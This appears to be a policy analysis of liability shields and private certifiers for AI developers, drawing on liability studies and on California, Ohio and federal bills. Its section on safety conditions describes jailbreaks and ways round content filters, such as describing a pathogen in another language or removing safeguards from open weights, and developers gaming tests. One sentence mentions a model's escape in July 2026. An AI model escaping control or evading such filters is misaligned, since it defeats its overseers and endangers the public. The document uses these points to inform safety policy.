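During the COVID-19 pandemic, about 43 states went further than malpractice caps, which leave most of a claim intact, and gave nursing homes some form of immunity from lawsuits related to the virus. UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities from COVID-19 malpractice* summarises a June 2026 study of 13,205 homes, which found that homes with immunity cut staffing by 2.5% compared with homes in other states, or almost eight hours of work a day in an average home.

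The cuts fell on nursing assistants, who do most of the direct care. Registered nurses, who often have administrative roles, worked as many hours as before. According to CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity*, the researchers think immunity gave managers less reason to search for staff when staff were scarce and expensive. The economic model predicts this behaviour under an unconditional shield.

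The comparison group was small because 86% of the homes had immunity, and the pandemic may have gone differently in the states without it. The study also did not measure whether residents came to more harm. In 23 states the immunity also covered a period before the law passed. Backdated immunity can't change care already given, so it can only take compensation away from people who were hurt.

### Small aircraft after 1994

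Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over planes built decades earlier. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars product liability claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old. A typical manufacturer faced up to 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 by 2001.

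Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, tested how losing the right to sue an aircraft's manufacturer affected accidents. They followed 20,000 aircraft from federal registration records between 1982 and 2003, and compared planes whose manufacturers could no longer be sued with planes whose manufacturers still could, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. The chance of an accident fell by about 11% when the right to sue ended, which at 1993 accident rates means roughly 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the figure in the published version as 13.6%.

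The moral hazard here had been on the side of the victims, the pilots and owners, who seem to have become more careful because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that night flying, which is much more dangerous than flying by day, fell by 67% from a low starting level, and that owners took about 5% of the affected planes out of active use.

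Two further tests support the result. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the Act also became less likely to crash, by a similar amount, and Helland and Tabarrok found no effect when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. The evidence is weakest in the narrowest comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, where accidents fell by about 15% but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The data on night flying cover only two years after the law.

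This study doesn't show whether a manufacturer with less to fear from liability would build a worse plane, which limits its value as evidence for shielding AI developers. The planes for which the law ended manufacturers' liability in 1994 had left the factory by 1976, so the change could not affect their design. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because the fixed designs let them isolate the response of pilots.

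Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to these costs. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The weakest step in this argument is attributing the whole fall in sales to liability, because people also stop buying planes in recessions and when fuel is expensive.

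### Tort reform and accidental deaths

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) makes the largest claim in favour of limiting liability. It compared accidental death rates, excluding road deaths, across US states from 1981 to 2000, and estimated that limits on lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Death rates were 3.5% lower with caps on noneconomic damages, 3.8% lower with limits on product liability, 2.6% lower with stricter standards of proof for punitive damages, and 4.9% lower with limits on the interest added to awards.

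They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that people took more care when they could expect less compensation. Their data could not separate these explanations, or distinguish the effect of doctors saving more patients from that of householders buying better ladders.

The estimate also depends on whether the model accounts for different trends across states. Some states were probably becoming safer faster than others before they changed their laws. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed for this by giving each state its own trend, three of the four reforms that had appeared to save lives no longer had a statistically significant effect. Caps on noneconomic damages were still associated with about 2% fewer deaths, but that result was only weakly significant.

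One reform was still associated with about 3.6% more deaths after the allowance for state trends. This reform, adopted in some states, reduces the damages award by whatever the victim has received from insurance. The natural explanation, which Rubin and Shepherd give, is that this reform can eliminate the injurer's payment, while the others only reduce it.

By contrast, a companion paper, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006), estimated that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths. Some reforms again seemed to reduce deaths and others to increase them, and the apparent effects of several reversed between the two papers. Stricter proof for punitive damages, for example, was associated with fewer non-road deaths but more road deaths. There is no obvious reason why drivers would respond to that rule in the opposite way from everyone else, and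 chance or some unmeasured difference between states seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Why the results differ

A limit on liability can affect accidents in at least three ways. It gives the injurer less reason to take care, and it gives the victim more reason to, because the victim can expect less compensation. If the limit makes a protective product cheaper, more people will use it. A study of total accidents measures the sum of these effects, which can be an increase in accidents in one industry and a decrease in another.

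The second effect was large for small aircraft because the pilot decides when to fly and in what weather. It should be close to zero in a nursing home, where residents can't hire more assistants. The third effect depends on what the defendant sells. Rubin and Shepherd point out that many American tort defendants are doctors or make medicines and safety equipment, so driving them out of business leads to deaths. Some AI products also protect people, including Ramakrishnan's example of a model that finds flaws in software, though it is less obvious that a companion chatbot does.

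Research on medical devices shows the first effect more clearly, because the manufacturer makes the safety decisions. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. According to a Cato Institute summary (2024), devices introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones, and the companies seemed to put more resources into safety technology. The companies also introduced new products much more slowly during the lawsuits. Patients mostly sue over a company's worst devices, so the next ones might have looked better even without the lawsuits, but the shift of resources towards safety is harder to explain this way.

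When several parties share responsibility for an accident, limiting one party's liability can also change how the others behave. Under the traditional American rule of joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any responsible party, however small its share of the responsibility. Many states have restricted this rule. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell in states that did so. They think potential injurers took more care, perhaps because they could no longer count on a richer defendant to pay. This matters for AI because a developer and the firm that adapts its model will often be joint defendants. Rubin and Shepherd, however, found that road deaths increased with the same reform, and they found no clear effect on other deaths.

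Researchers have also long disagreed about the effects of no-fault car insurance, which pays crash victims directly and has replaced lawsuits in some places. Of the 11 studies that van Rooij and Brownlee list, six found that fatal accidents rose, by between 2% and 15%, and five found no effect. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes whatever the law, since they may die in them. An AI company's managers do not share the danger in that way, so their behaviour may depend more on money.

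### Section 230 and online platforms

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. A second clause protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith. Congress was reacting to a 1995 decision in which a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Under that reasoning, a service that checked nothing would have been safer from liability. Ramakrishnan worries that liability could discourage research into a model's dangers in the same way.

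Congress removed that obstacle to moderation without requiring any moderation in return. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, a man sued a dating app company for negligence and defective design. His former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the app to send hundreds of strangers to the man's home and workplace, and the man had complained to the company repeatedly. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of those claims in 2019, largely because of Section 230, so Grindr did not have to show that it had taken any precaution. Courts have since narrowed the protection somewhat. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another appeals court allowed parents to sue over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned the company's own design.

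Nobody has a good measurement of Section 230's effect on safety. The law applied to every American platform at once, which left no comparison group, and it passed in 1996, when the web was so small that earlier figures would be of little use. Large platforms moderate a great deal, probably because users and advertisers leave if they don't. Nobody knows how much more they would have moderated under threat of liability.

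In 2018 Congress removed platforms' immunity for some claims about sex trafficking, and Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, closed its personal ads section within days. This suggests that platforms respond to liability, but they may do so by dropping a service rather than making it safer. The closure doesn't show whether trafficking fell, because people who lose one website can move to another.

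Section 230 is relevant to AI shields mainly as a precedent. It covers only information that someone else provides, so it probably does not protect AI developers from liability for text their models generate.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act is the closest existing model for a safe harbour based on safety standards. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* explains that the Act, signed in August 2018, gives an organisation an affirmative defence against tort claims over a data breach if its security programme conforms to a recognised framework. The programme must be in writing and be designed to protect personal information against foreseeable threats. Frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, qualify. Goering Center's *Ohio’s new data protection act* (2019) adds that businesses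 subject to certain federal privacy rules can rely on those, and that firms handling payment cards can use the card industry's standard.

Ohio's law gives a legal defence to firms that follow the frameworks, but it does not fine firms that ignore them. *Ohio's Data Protection Act* (Burgess, 2018) contrasts it with privacy laws in California and Colorado that use punitive measures.

That defence may be hard to use. ZwillGen, a law firm, pointed out that some of the standards, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a business may struggle to prove that it conformed. It would have to do so after a breach, when the plaintiff's lawyers can point to whatever went wrong. A developer relying on an AI safe harbour would have the same trouble if nobody could certify its compliance in advance.

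No published study has measured whether the Act led firms to adopt better security or reduced the number of breaches. Researchers would need to know which firms had conforming programmes before and after 2018, and firms rarely disclose this. Breach counts are also a flawed measure, because a firm with better monitoring will discover and report more breaches. A study is still possible in principle, because Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021 and researchers could compare states that acted at different times.

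There are theoretical reasons to think the effect was small. Victims of data breaches often struggle to prove a loss that courts will compensate, so the defence removes only a modest liability. The firms that gain most from it are those with a lot at stake, and they may have had good security already.

### How closely these cases resemble a language model developer

| Case | Who could still reduce the risk | How often harm occurs | Are the victims customers? |
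|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice caps | Doctors and hospitals | Often | Yes |
| Nursing-home immunity | Managers of the home | Often | Yes |
| Older small aircraft | Pilots and owners | About 1,800 accidents in 1993 | Mostly |
| Section 230 | Platforms and the people who post | Constantly | Some are, many are not |
| Ohio's defence | Firms that hold personal data | Often | Usually |
| Language model developer | The developer, firms that adapt the model, and users | Small harms often, disasters very rarely | Some are, but the neighbour is not |

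A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or close a dangerous account at any time. In that respect it is more like the nursing home, whose managers decide each week how many staff to employ, than the maker of a 30-year-old plane. A developer that has published a model's weights is more like the aircraft maker. It can't repair the copies that other people hold, and excusing it from liability for those copies would not make them more dangerous, but the prospect of being excused could affect what it publishes next.

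The evidence covers only harms that happen often. Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11% change because small planes crash more than a thousand times a year, and the hospital studies draw on far more injuries than that. Nobody could run such a study on a kind of disaster that has happened once or never, so the liability limits for nuclear plants and space launches are also hard to judge from accident records. The research can therefore help a legislature assess a shield for everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, but only theory is available for an accident like the $10 billion one in the earlier example.

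The neighbour is worse off than almost anyone in these studies. A pilot who can't sue can avoid flying at night, and a business that can't sue a developer can check the model's work more carefully before relying on it. A patient may get cheaper treatment when doctors pay less for insurance. A lower subscription price doesn't help the neighbour, and she can't guard against an attack planned in conversations she has never seen.

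## Choosing the safety measures and checking that they are in place

The worked examples assumed that everyone could tell whether a developer had measure A in place. A real statute has to define the measure, and somebody has to check that the developer has complied. Current laws and bills mostly rely on four conditions: publishing documents, following a named standard, adopting specific safeguards, and reaching a tested result.

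### Four ways to word one safeguard

The table applies each condition to a model's refusal to help people make biological weapons. The wordings are illustrative and do not come from any bill.

| Condition | What the statute might require |
|---|---|
| Publishing documents | The developer publishes a plan for stopping its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and follows it. |
| Following a named standard | The developer manages the risk of biological misuse according to a named industry standard. |
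| Adopting specific safeguards | The developer runs a filter on every conversation that blocks requests for help with listed pathogens. |
| Reaching a tested result | Outside experts who try to get dangerous help from the model succeed in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. |

Publication is the easiest condition to check, because anyone can see whether a developer's safety framework is on its website. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for specified high-risk situations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The statute's wording stays current for longer because each developer revises its own framework as its models change. But each developer also decides how much to promise, so a company that promises only to consider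 biological risks before each release can comply by discussing them at a meeting.

An outside audit doesn't solve this if the auditor only compares the company's conduct with its own plan. An early version of the California Act required a yearly audit of that kind, but the legislature dropped it. Illinois enacted a similar requirement in 2026. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, licensed organisations would assess whether a very large developer's plan, if followed properly, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Assessing the plan itself is better, but two competent auditors could easily reach different conclusions.

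Naming a standard takes the choice of safety measures away from the developer. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, urged California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A developer can prove compliance fairly easily if somebody issues certificates for the standard. Otherwise, after something has gone wrong, it must convince a court that it complied, which is the problem ZwillGen found in Ohio's cybersecurity law.

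Standards are slow to write. The California Chamber of Commerce, which favours them, describes thousands of experts working in specialised committees over many years. A statute that names the 2026 edition will soon refer to an outdated one, but naming "the current edition" lets a private committee change what the law requires. If the standard mainly concerns management, a developer can also comply by keeping a register of biological risks, training its staff and holding regular reviews, and still sell a model that explains how to grow a pathogen.

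Requirements that name specific safeguards are more concrete, and an inspector can see whether a filter, for example, is running. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several safeguards that only a developer could take charge of, including monitoring for illicit requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and giving the government models to test before release. But requirements of this kind probably go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round each filter. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned California that technical requirements written into statute might be obsolete before anyone implemented them.

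A developer could satisfy the filter requirement with a poor filter, such as one that recognises a pathogen's name in English but misses a description of it in Portuguese. If the legislature then specifies how well the filter must work, it is really setting a test. Filters are also poorly suited to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor use, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Such a developer could meet the condition at release but have no control over whether the filter stayed in place.

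Requiring a tested result comes closest to what the legislature wants. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models in four areas, including biological weapons, with power to block the release of models that fail. Proving compliance can take thousands of attempts. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts, testers who make 1,000 independent attempts have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A model that only just met that target would still give an attacker who tried 1,000 times about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

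A passing score goes out of date as soon as someone finds a better jailbreak or the developer changes the model, even if the wording of the test lasts for years. Developers can also train a model on the kind of questions they expect, or submit a more cautious version than the one they sell. A model that refused every question about biology would pass too, but it would be useless to vaccine researchers. A good test therefore has to use questions the developer hasn't seen, cover the version on sale and count unnecessary refusals.

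The best condition to set depends partly on the legal tool. A developer facing a fine needs to know in advance exactly what to do, which favours requiring publication or a specific safeguard. Requiring a tested result suits a voluntary liability shield better, because a developer can find out whether it passes before relying on the protection. But few legislatures employ anyone who could write a test for biological misuse, let alone revise it every few months. Ball proposes having private certifiers write and revise the tests instead.

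### Ball's private certifiers

Ball wrote the framework while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since promoted the idea in several states. Under the framework, a government commission would license private certifiers. In a federal version, the commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, alongside members appointed by Congress and the president. It could investigate certifiers and cancel their licences, but it could not make broad rules of its own.

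Each certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a certifier, meets its standards and submits to an audit every year. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and methods, partly because he expects AI to automate much of the auditing and thinks no one yet knows how best to do it. Some certifiers could specialise, for example in open-weight models.

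In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. This would probably protect it from the neighbour's claim. The safe harbour would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from its internal use of a model. It would not have covered the escape of OpenAI's model in July 2026.

A developer loses its protection if its certifier withdraws its certificate because the developer has stopped meeting the standards. If the commission cancels the certifier's licence, every developer that certifier covers loses its protection.

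Ball would assess the company as a whole, including its research practices and all its models. He points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one fixed model would soon be out of date. The first bill based on this general approach instead called for certifying individual models.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, originally offered California developers much the same exchange. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would license the certifiers for three-year terms. Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering audits before and after release, high-impact dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whistleblower protections, and which model updates would require a new certificate. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it.

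A certificate in force at the time of an injury gave the defendant an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. Certifiers had to withdraw certificates from models that did not meet the requirements. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it systematically ignored the plan, if it lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

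The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that this was close to total immunity. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and to clarify that certificates applied to particular models and applications, not to companies. The bill stalled later that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back in 2026 with a different legal protection, and to have lawmakers introduce similar bills elsewhere.

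The revised bill ended up with no liability shield. By January 2026, it made a new state commission responsible for licensing, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records TechNet's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The June version had the commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a tougher one for best practice. Later amendments removed the commission and the standards.

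Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they check. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but developers may have to wait another year to hire a designated organisation.

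No developer has to hire an auditor. If somebody later sues, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This changes little, because juries could already hear such evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, argued in 2025 that courts should keep treating compliance with a certifier's standards only as evidence.

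The audits the law defines are also narrower than those in Ball's framework. They assess the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. For biological weapons, that probably means checking the controls behind the plan the developer must already publish, though an organisation could choose to test the model too. At the same time, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

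### Ohio's bill and the other proposals

Ohio's HB 628 still offers the original bargain. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general licenses each certifier for particular risks. An applicant that wanted to certify models against biological misuse would have to define an acceptable level of safety, then propose measurable outcomes, starting figures, targets, data sources and methods of measurement. This is a tested-result condition, except that the certifier writes the test and the attorney general approves it.

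A verified developer or deployer gets a rebuttable presumption against liability, but only for injuries arising from a risk the certifier has verified. A certificate covering biological weapons risk would therefore not help against the neighbour's claim. This improves on the original SB 813, under which a certificate for a model could block claims over dangers nobody had examined.

The certifier must keep monitoring the model. It must withdraw verification from a developer that fails to meet the certifier's requirements, cooperate with monitoring, follow its own AI policies or make the corrections the certifier prescribes. The attorney general must revoke the certifier's licence on much the same grounds as in the original SB 813, but may first give the certifier a chance to fix the problem.

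The bill had three committee hearings in March 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists no vote. The bill will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes it. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills, expected it to affect very few civil cases in the near term.

Virginia and Connecticut passed more modest laws. Virginia's HB 797, as introduced, would have had the state's information technology agency license certifiers, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only required a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. Connecticut created a pilot programme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The Connecticut General Assembly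 (2026) places the pilot in SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed, while Fathom attributes it to HB 5222. In Minnesota, a bill to license certifiers went to a House committee on 23 March 2026, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026).

The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also uses licensed certifiers but makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers. According to BillTrack50, it would also override similar state auditing requirements. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It too will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

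### Certifiers that developers pay

The Senate Judiciary Committee's main worry about private certifiers was a race to the bottom. Developers choose and pay the organisations that judge them, so a certifier that wants more business has a reason to be lenient. Under the original SB 813, the harshest penalty for a lenient certifier was losing its licence.

Ball replies that this loss would hurt the developers too. If one client of a lax certifier causes a major harm and the commission cancels the certifier's licence, all the other clients lose their protection. A sensible developer would therefore avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. Ball concedes that cancelling a licence is a blunt measure and intends it for serious misconduct.

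The commission's power to cancel a certifier's licence is a weaker deterrent than it looks if the commission acts only after an accident. Under both the original SB 813 and Ohio's bill, the developer's protection depends on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, so cancelling the licence later would not remove the protection for that injury. In the earlier example, a certifier that let a developer skip measure A would save the developer $20 million a year. With a 1% chance of an accident each year, the developer could expect to save that much annually for about a century before an accident exposed the certifier. Ohio's bill does let a victim overcome the presumption by proving certain kinds of misconduct, such as misleading the certifier, but an honest developer with a lenient certifier might not have committed any.

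A commission could also be too reluctant to cancel certifiers' licences, especially those of certifiers with many clients, because cancelling a licence would expose careful companies to lawsuits over somebody else's failure. Ohio's rule also requires revocation whenever a verified model causes a material harm of the type the certifier was meant to prevent. For a danger like self-harm, where a chatbot has millions of users, even a good certifier might soon have such a case, and the attorney general would then have to rely on the power to give certifiers a second chance. For biological weapons, revocation might come only after a catastrophe.

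Ball's framework therefore depends on the commission catching bad certifiers before an accident, through the periodic audits he proposes. Rules on how certifiers are paid can help. California's new law lets a certifier charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate but forbids payment that depends on the result. But a company unhappy with its result can still hire a different certifier the next year. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer. It has also suggested that evaluators publish their reviews and any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

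Lawmakers could also let victims sue a careless certifier. A June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act did the opposite and gave certifiers their own liability shield, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a shield might attract more organisations to this new and risky work, but it would also remove one of the few financial reasons for a certifier to refuse to certify a client.

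There may be little competition among certifiers at first. Several industry groups, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, have described the current supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that only a handful of organisations probably had the expertise to qualify, and named itself as one of them. A sponsor that hopes to become a certifier has an interest in the bill, although Fathom says it accepts no donations from corporations.

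### Who can supervise the certifiers

Critics of the original SB 813 doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical skill or the staff to judge certifiers' plans. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as unknown and potentially significant. A group of consumer and child-safety organisations added that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to license at least one certifier even if none was good enough.

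The Chamber of Commerce objected to moving the job to a commission, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law relies on an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups bring in expertise, but some of it will come from the companies the certifiers are supposed to check.

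Ohio's bill keeps the attorney general in charge, with an advisory council that can take over the licensing. Council members may not work for AI developers or own shares in AI companies, except through funds, and must wait a year after leaving before they join a developer or certifier. These rules are stricter than those for California's working groups, and they may exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Ball suggests milder limits for certifiers' staff, such as making them sell their shares or capping the proportion who come from the industry. The supervisor probably has less need for people who can build a model than for people who can judge a certifier's tests, some of whom it could find in universities.

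### Audits that go out of date

A developer might pass a yearly audit in January and change its model in March. If the new version hurts someone in April, the certificate from the January audit gives a court very little information about the model that caused the injury. A shield that depends on a valid certificate may protect the developer anyway.

Ohio would rely on continuous monitoring. Certifiers would have to require developers to disclose new risks and material changes, including those from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A certifier could also update its own tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to ask questions or reject the change. This makes it easier to respond to a new jailbreak, but a certifier could also loosen a test, and developers might benefit for months before the attorney general rejected the change. A legislature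 could avoid that by letting certifiers tighten tests immediately but requiring approval before they loosen any.

Monitoring doesn't fully address the Judiciary Committee's concern about "check-the-box" safety. A certified developer may still do only what the certifier asks, like the one that stopped at measure A. Ohio's duty to report newly identified risks could make this worse, because a developer can avoid having to report new risks by not looking for them. A certifier would need to test for unexpected problems itself or require the developer to pay someone else to do so.

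### Developers that stay out

All the state schemes are voluntary, so the developers most likely to cause harm may never apply. As the earlier calculations showed, a company with few assets gains little from a shield.

Ball accepts that developers can choose between certification and ordinary liability, and he wants the two systems to compete. He also expects developers to seek certification for the sake of their reputation, because large business customers, especially in regulated industries, will want evidence that a model is safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee similarly suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward without immunity. California's law will now test whether it is. If many developers pay for audits that earn them no liability shield, other states will have less reason to offer one.

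The prospect of a better reputation won't persuade a developer to seek certification if its customers don't care about safety or if it gives its model away. The FRONTIER Act would make certification compulsory, but its assessment duty applies only to "very large" developers, which BillTrack50 describes in terms of revenue and development spending. A small company that adapted a published model and removed its protections against biological misuse would probably fall below the threshold, and it would have no reason to seek certification voluntarily.

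## Drafting a liability shield

How much a developer gains by meeting a safety condition depends on how the shield is worded. A drafter has to decide which claims the shield blocks, how firmly it blocks them and who has to prove that the developer met the condition. The drafter should also specify what misconduct forfeits the protection and when the protection ends. Two bills, neither of which is law, are worth reading closely because they offer strong protection in return for published documents: the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444.

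### Which claims the shield blocks

A shield can define the claims it covers by the kind of harm, how someone was using the model or who is suing. SB 3444 covers only catastrophes. The RISE Act covers only errors that occur while a licensed professional is using the model to serve a client. Neither would affect the neighbour's claim, because her attacker injured one person and wasn't a professional at work.

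Blocking a claim does the least harm when the injured person has other protection. A business customer can negotiate a contract with the developer, and a patient can sue the doctor. A stranger can do neither, so a drafter who shares Weil and Arnold's concern for third parties could limit the shield to claims by the developer's own customers.

The text also has to specify which legal theories and defendants the shield covers. A shield against negligence claims alone would leave the developer open to a product liability claim over the same injury. A shield that protects the developer but not the firm that adapted its model could leave that firm paying the whole award in a state with joint and several liability, and the firm would soon ask for its own shield.

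### One lawsuit under six rules

Suppose a legislature writes a shield that does cover the neighbour's claim, and it protects any developer that tested its model on conversations with deluded users before releasing it. She sues for negligence, and nobody disputes causation. Her lawyers have found messages in which engineers warned that the model went along with delusions and managers put off a fix. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally wins if the jury thinks her claim is more likely true than not, so a jury that is 70% sure the developer was careless should find for her.

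The table shows who wins under six rules. The last column covers a case where the test records are missing and the jury thinks the tests are as likely as not to have taken place.

| Rule | Tests proved, jury 70% sure of carelessness | Tests proved, jury 95% sure of carelessness | Tests in doubt, jury 70% sure of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Testing is only evidence of care | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |
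| Presumption of care, rebuttable by ordinary evidence | Neighbour | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Presumption of care, rebuttable only by "clear and convincing" evidence | Developer | Neighbour | Neighbour |
| Affirmative defence | Developer | Developer | Neighbour |
| Immunity, unless she proves there were no tests | Developer | Developer | Developer |

An ordinary presumption of care, which a legislature might offer developers as a compromise, changes nothing because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Under the default in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it, which any plaintiff with a case worth taking to trial will have. A presumption of care does more where the developer would otherwise have to show it was careful, as it would under Ramakrishnan's proposal to presume negligence when a model malfunctions.

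For a presumption to have much force in a negligence case, the drafter has to raise the standard of proof, as in the table's fourth row, or limit what can rebut it. Texas limits the rebuttal in its general product liability law. A manufacturer that complied with mandatory federal safety standards is presumed not liable for the product's design. The injured person can rebut this only by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. A similar rule for AI would let the neighbour argue that the required tests were too easy.

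An affirmative defence rules out that argument. If the developer proves that it ran the tests, the jury must find in its favour, even if they are certain that the developer was careless. But the developer has the burden of proof and loses the case if its records are missing, so it has a strong reason to keep good ones. If the neighbour had to prove that no tests took place, the developer would benefit from poor records.

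Immunity differs from an affirmative defence mostly in its timing. A judge may dismiss a claim before the plaintiff's lawyers have seen any documents, which saves the developer legal fees and keeps its engineers' messages private. Early dismissal works well when the judge can see from the complaint that the immunity applies. When the immunity depends on whether the developer ran adequate tests, someone has to examine the facts, and courts usually expect the party claiming an immunity to show that it qualifies. A conditional immunity will therefore often work much like an affirmative defence. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 specifies who must prove that the developer met the conditions, so courts would have to decide.

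### Forfeiting and losing the protection

If developers lost the shield through ordinary carelessness, it would protect them only from strict liability, so drafters let developers keep it unless their conduct is worse than that. Ball set the threshold at gross negligence, which is conduct far below ordinary care, and the original SB 813 set it at intentional misconduct. The RISE Act and SB 3444 set it at recklessness, which roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

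The engineers' messages would help the neighbour prove recklessness if she could show that the managers had read them. A rival developer that never studied how its model treats deluded users would have no such messages and would keep its shield. A developer could therefore lose its whole defence because it did the research that Ramakrishnan wants to protect. One remedy is to list omissions that forfeit the shield regardless of what the developer knew, such as releasing a model without looking for a danger that other developers routinely test for.

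A shield should also end at some point. It might lapse when the developer releases a new version or learns of a serious fault, or on a fixed date. A fixed date suits AI because the legislature could reconsider the shield once courts had settled whether a chatbot is a product. In each case, the statute should state which date, such as the date of release or the date of injury, determines whether the shield applies to a particular claim.

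### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still lists the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) shows no co-sponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

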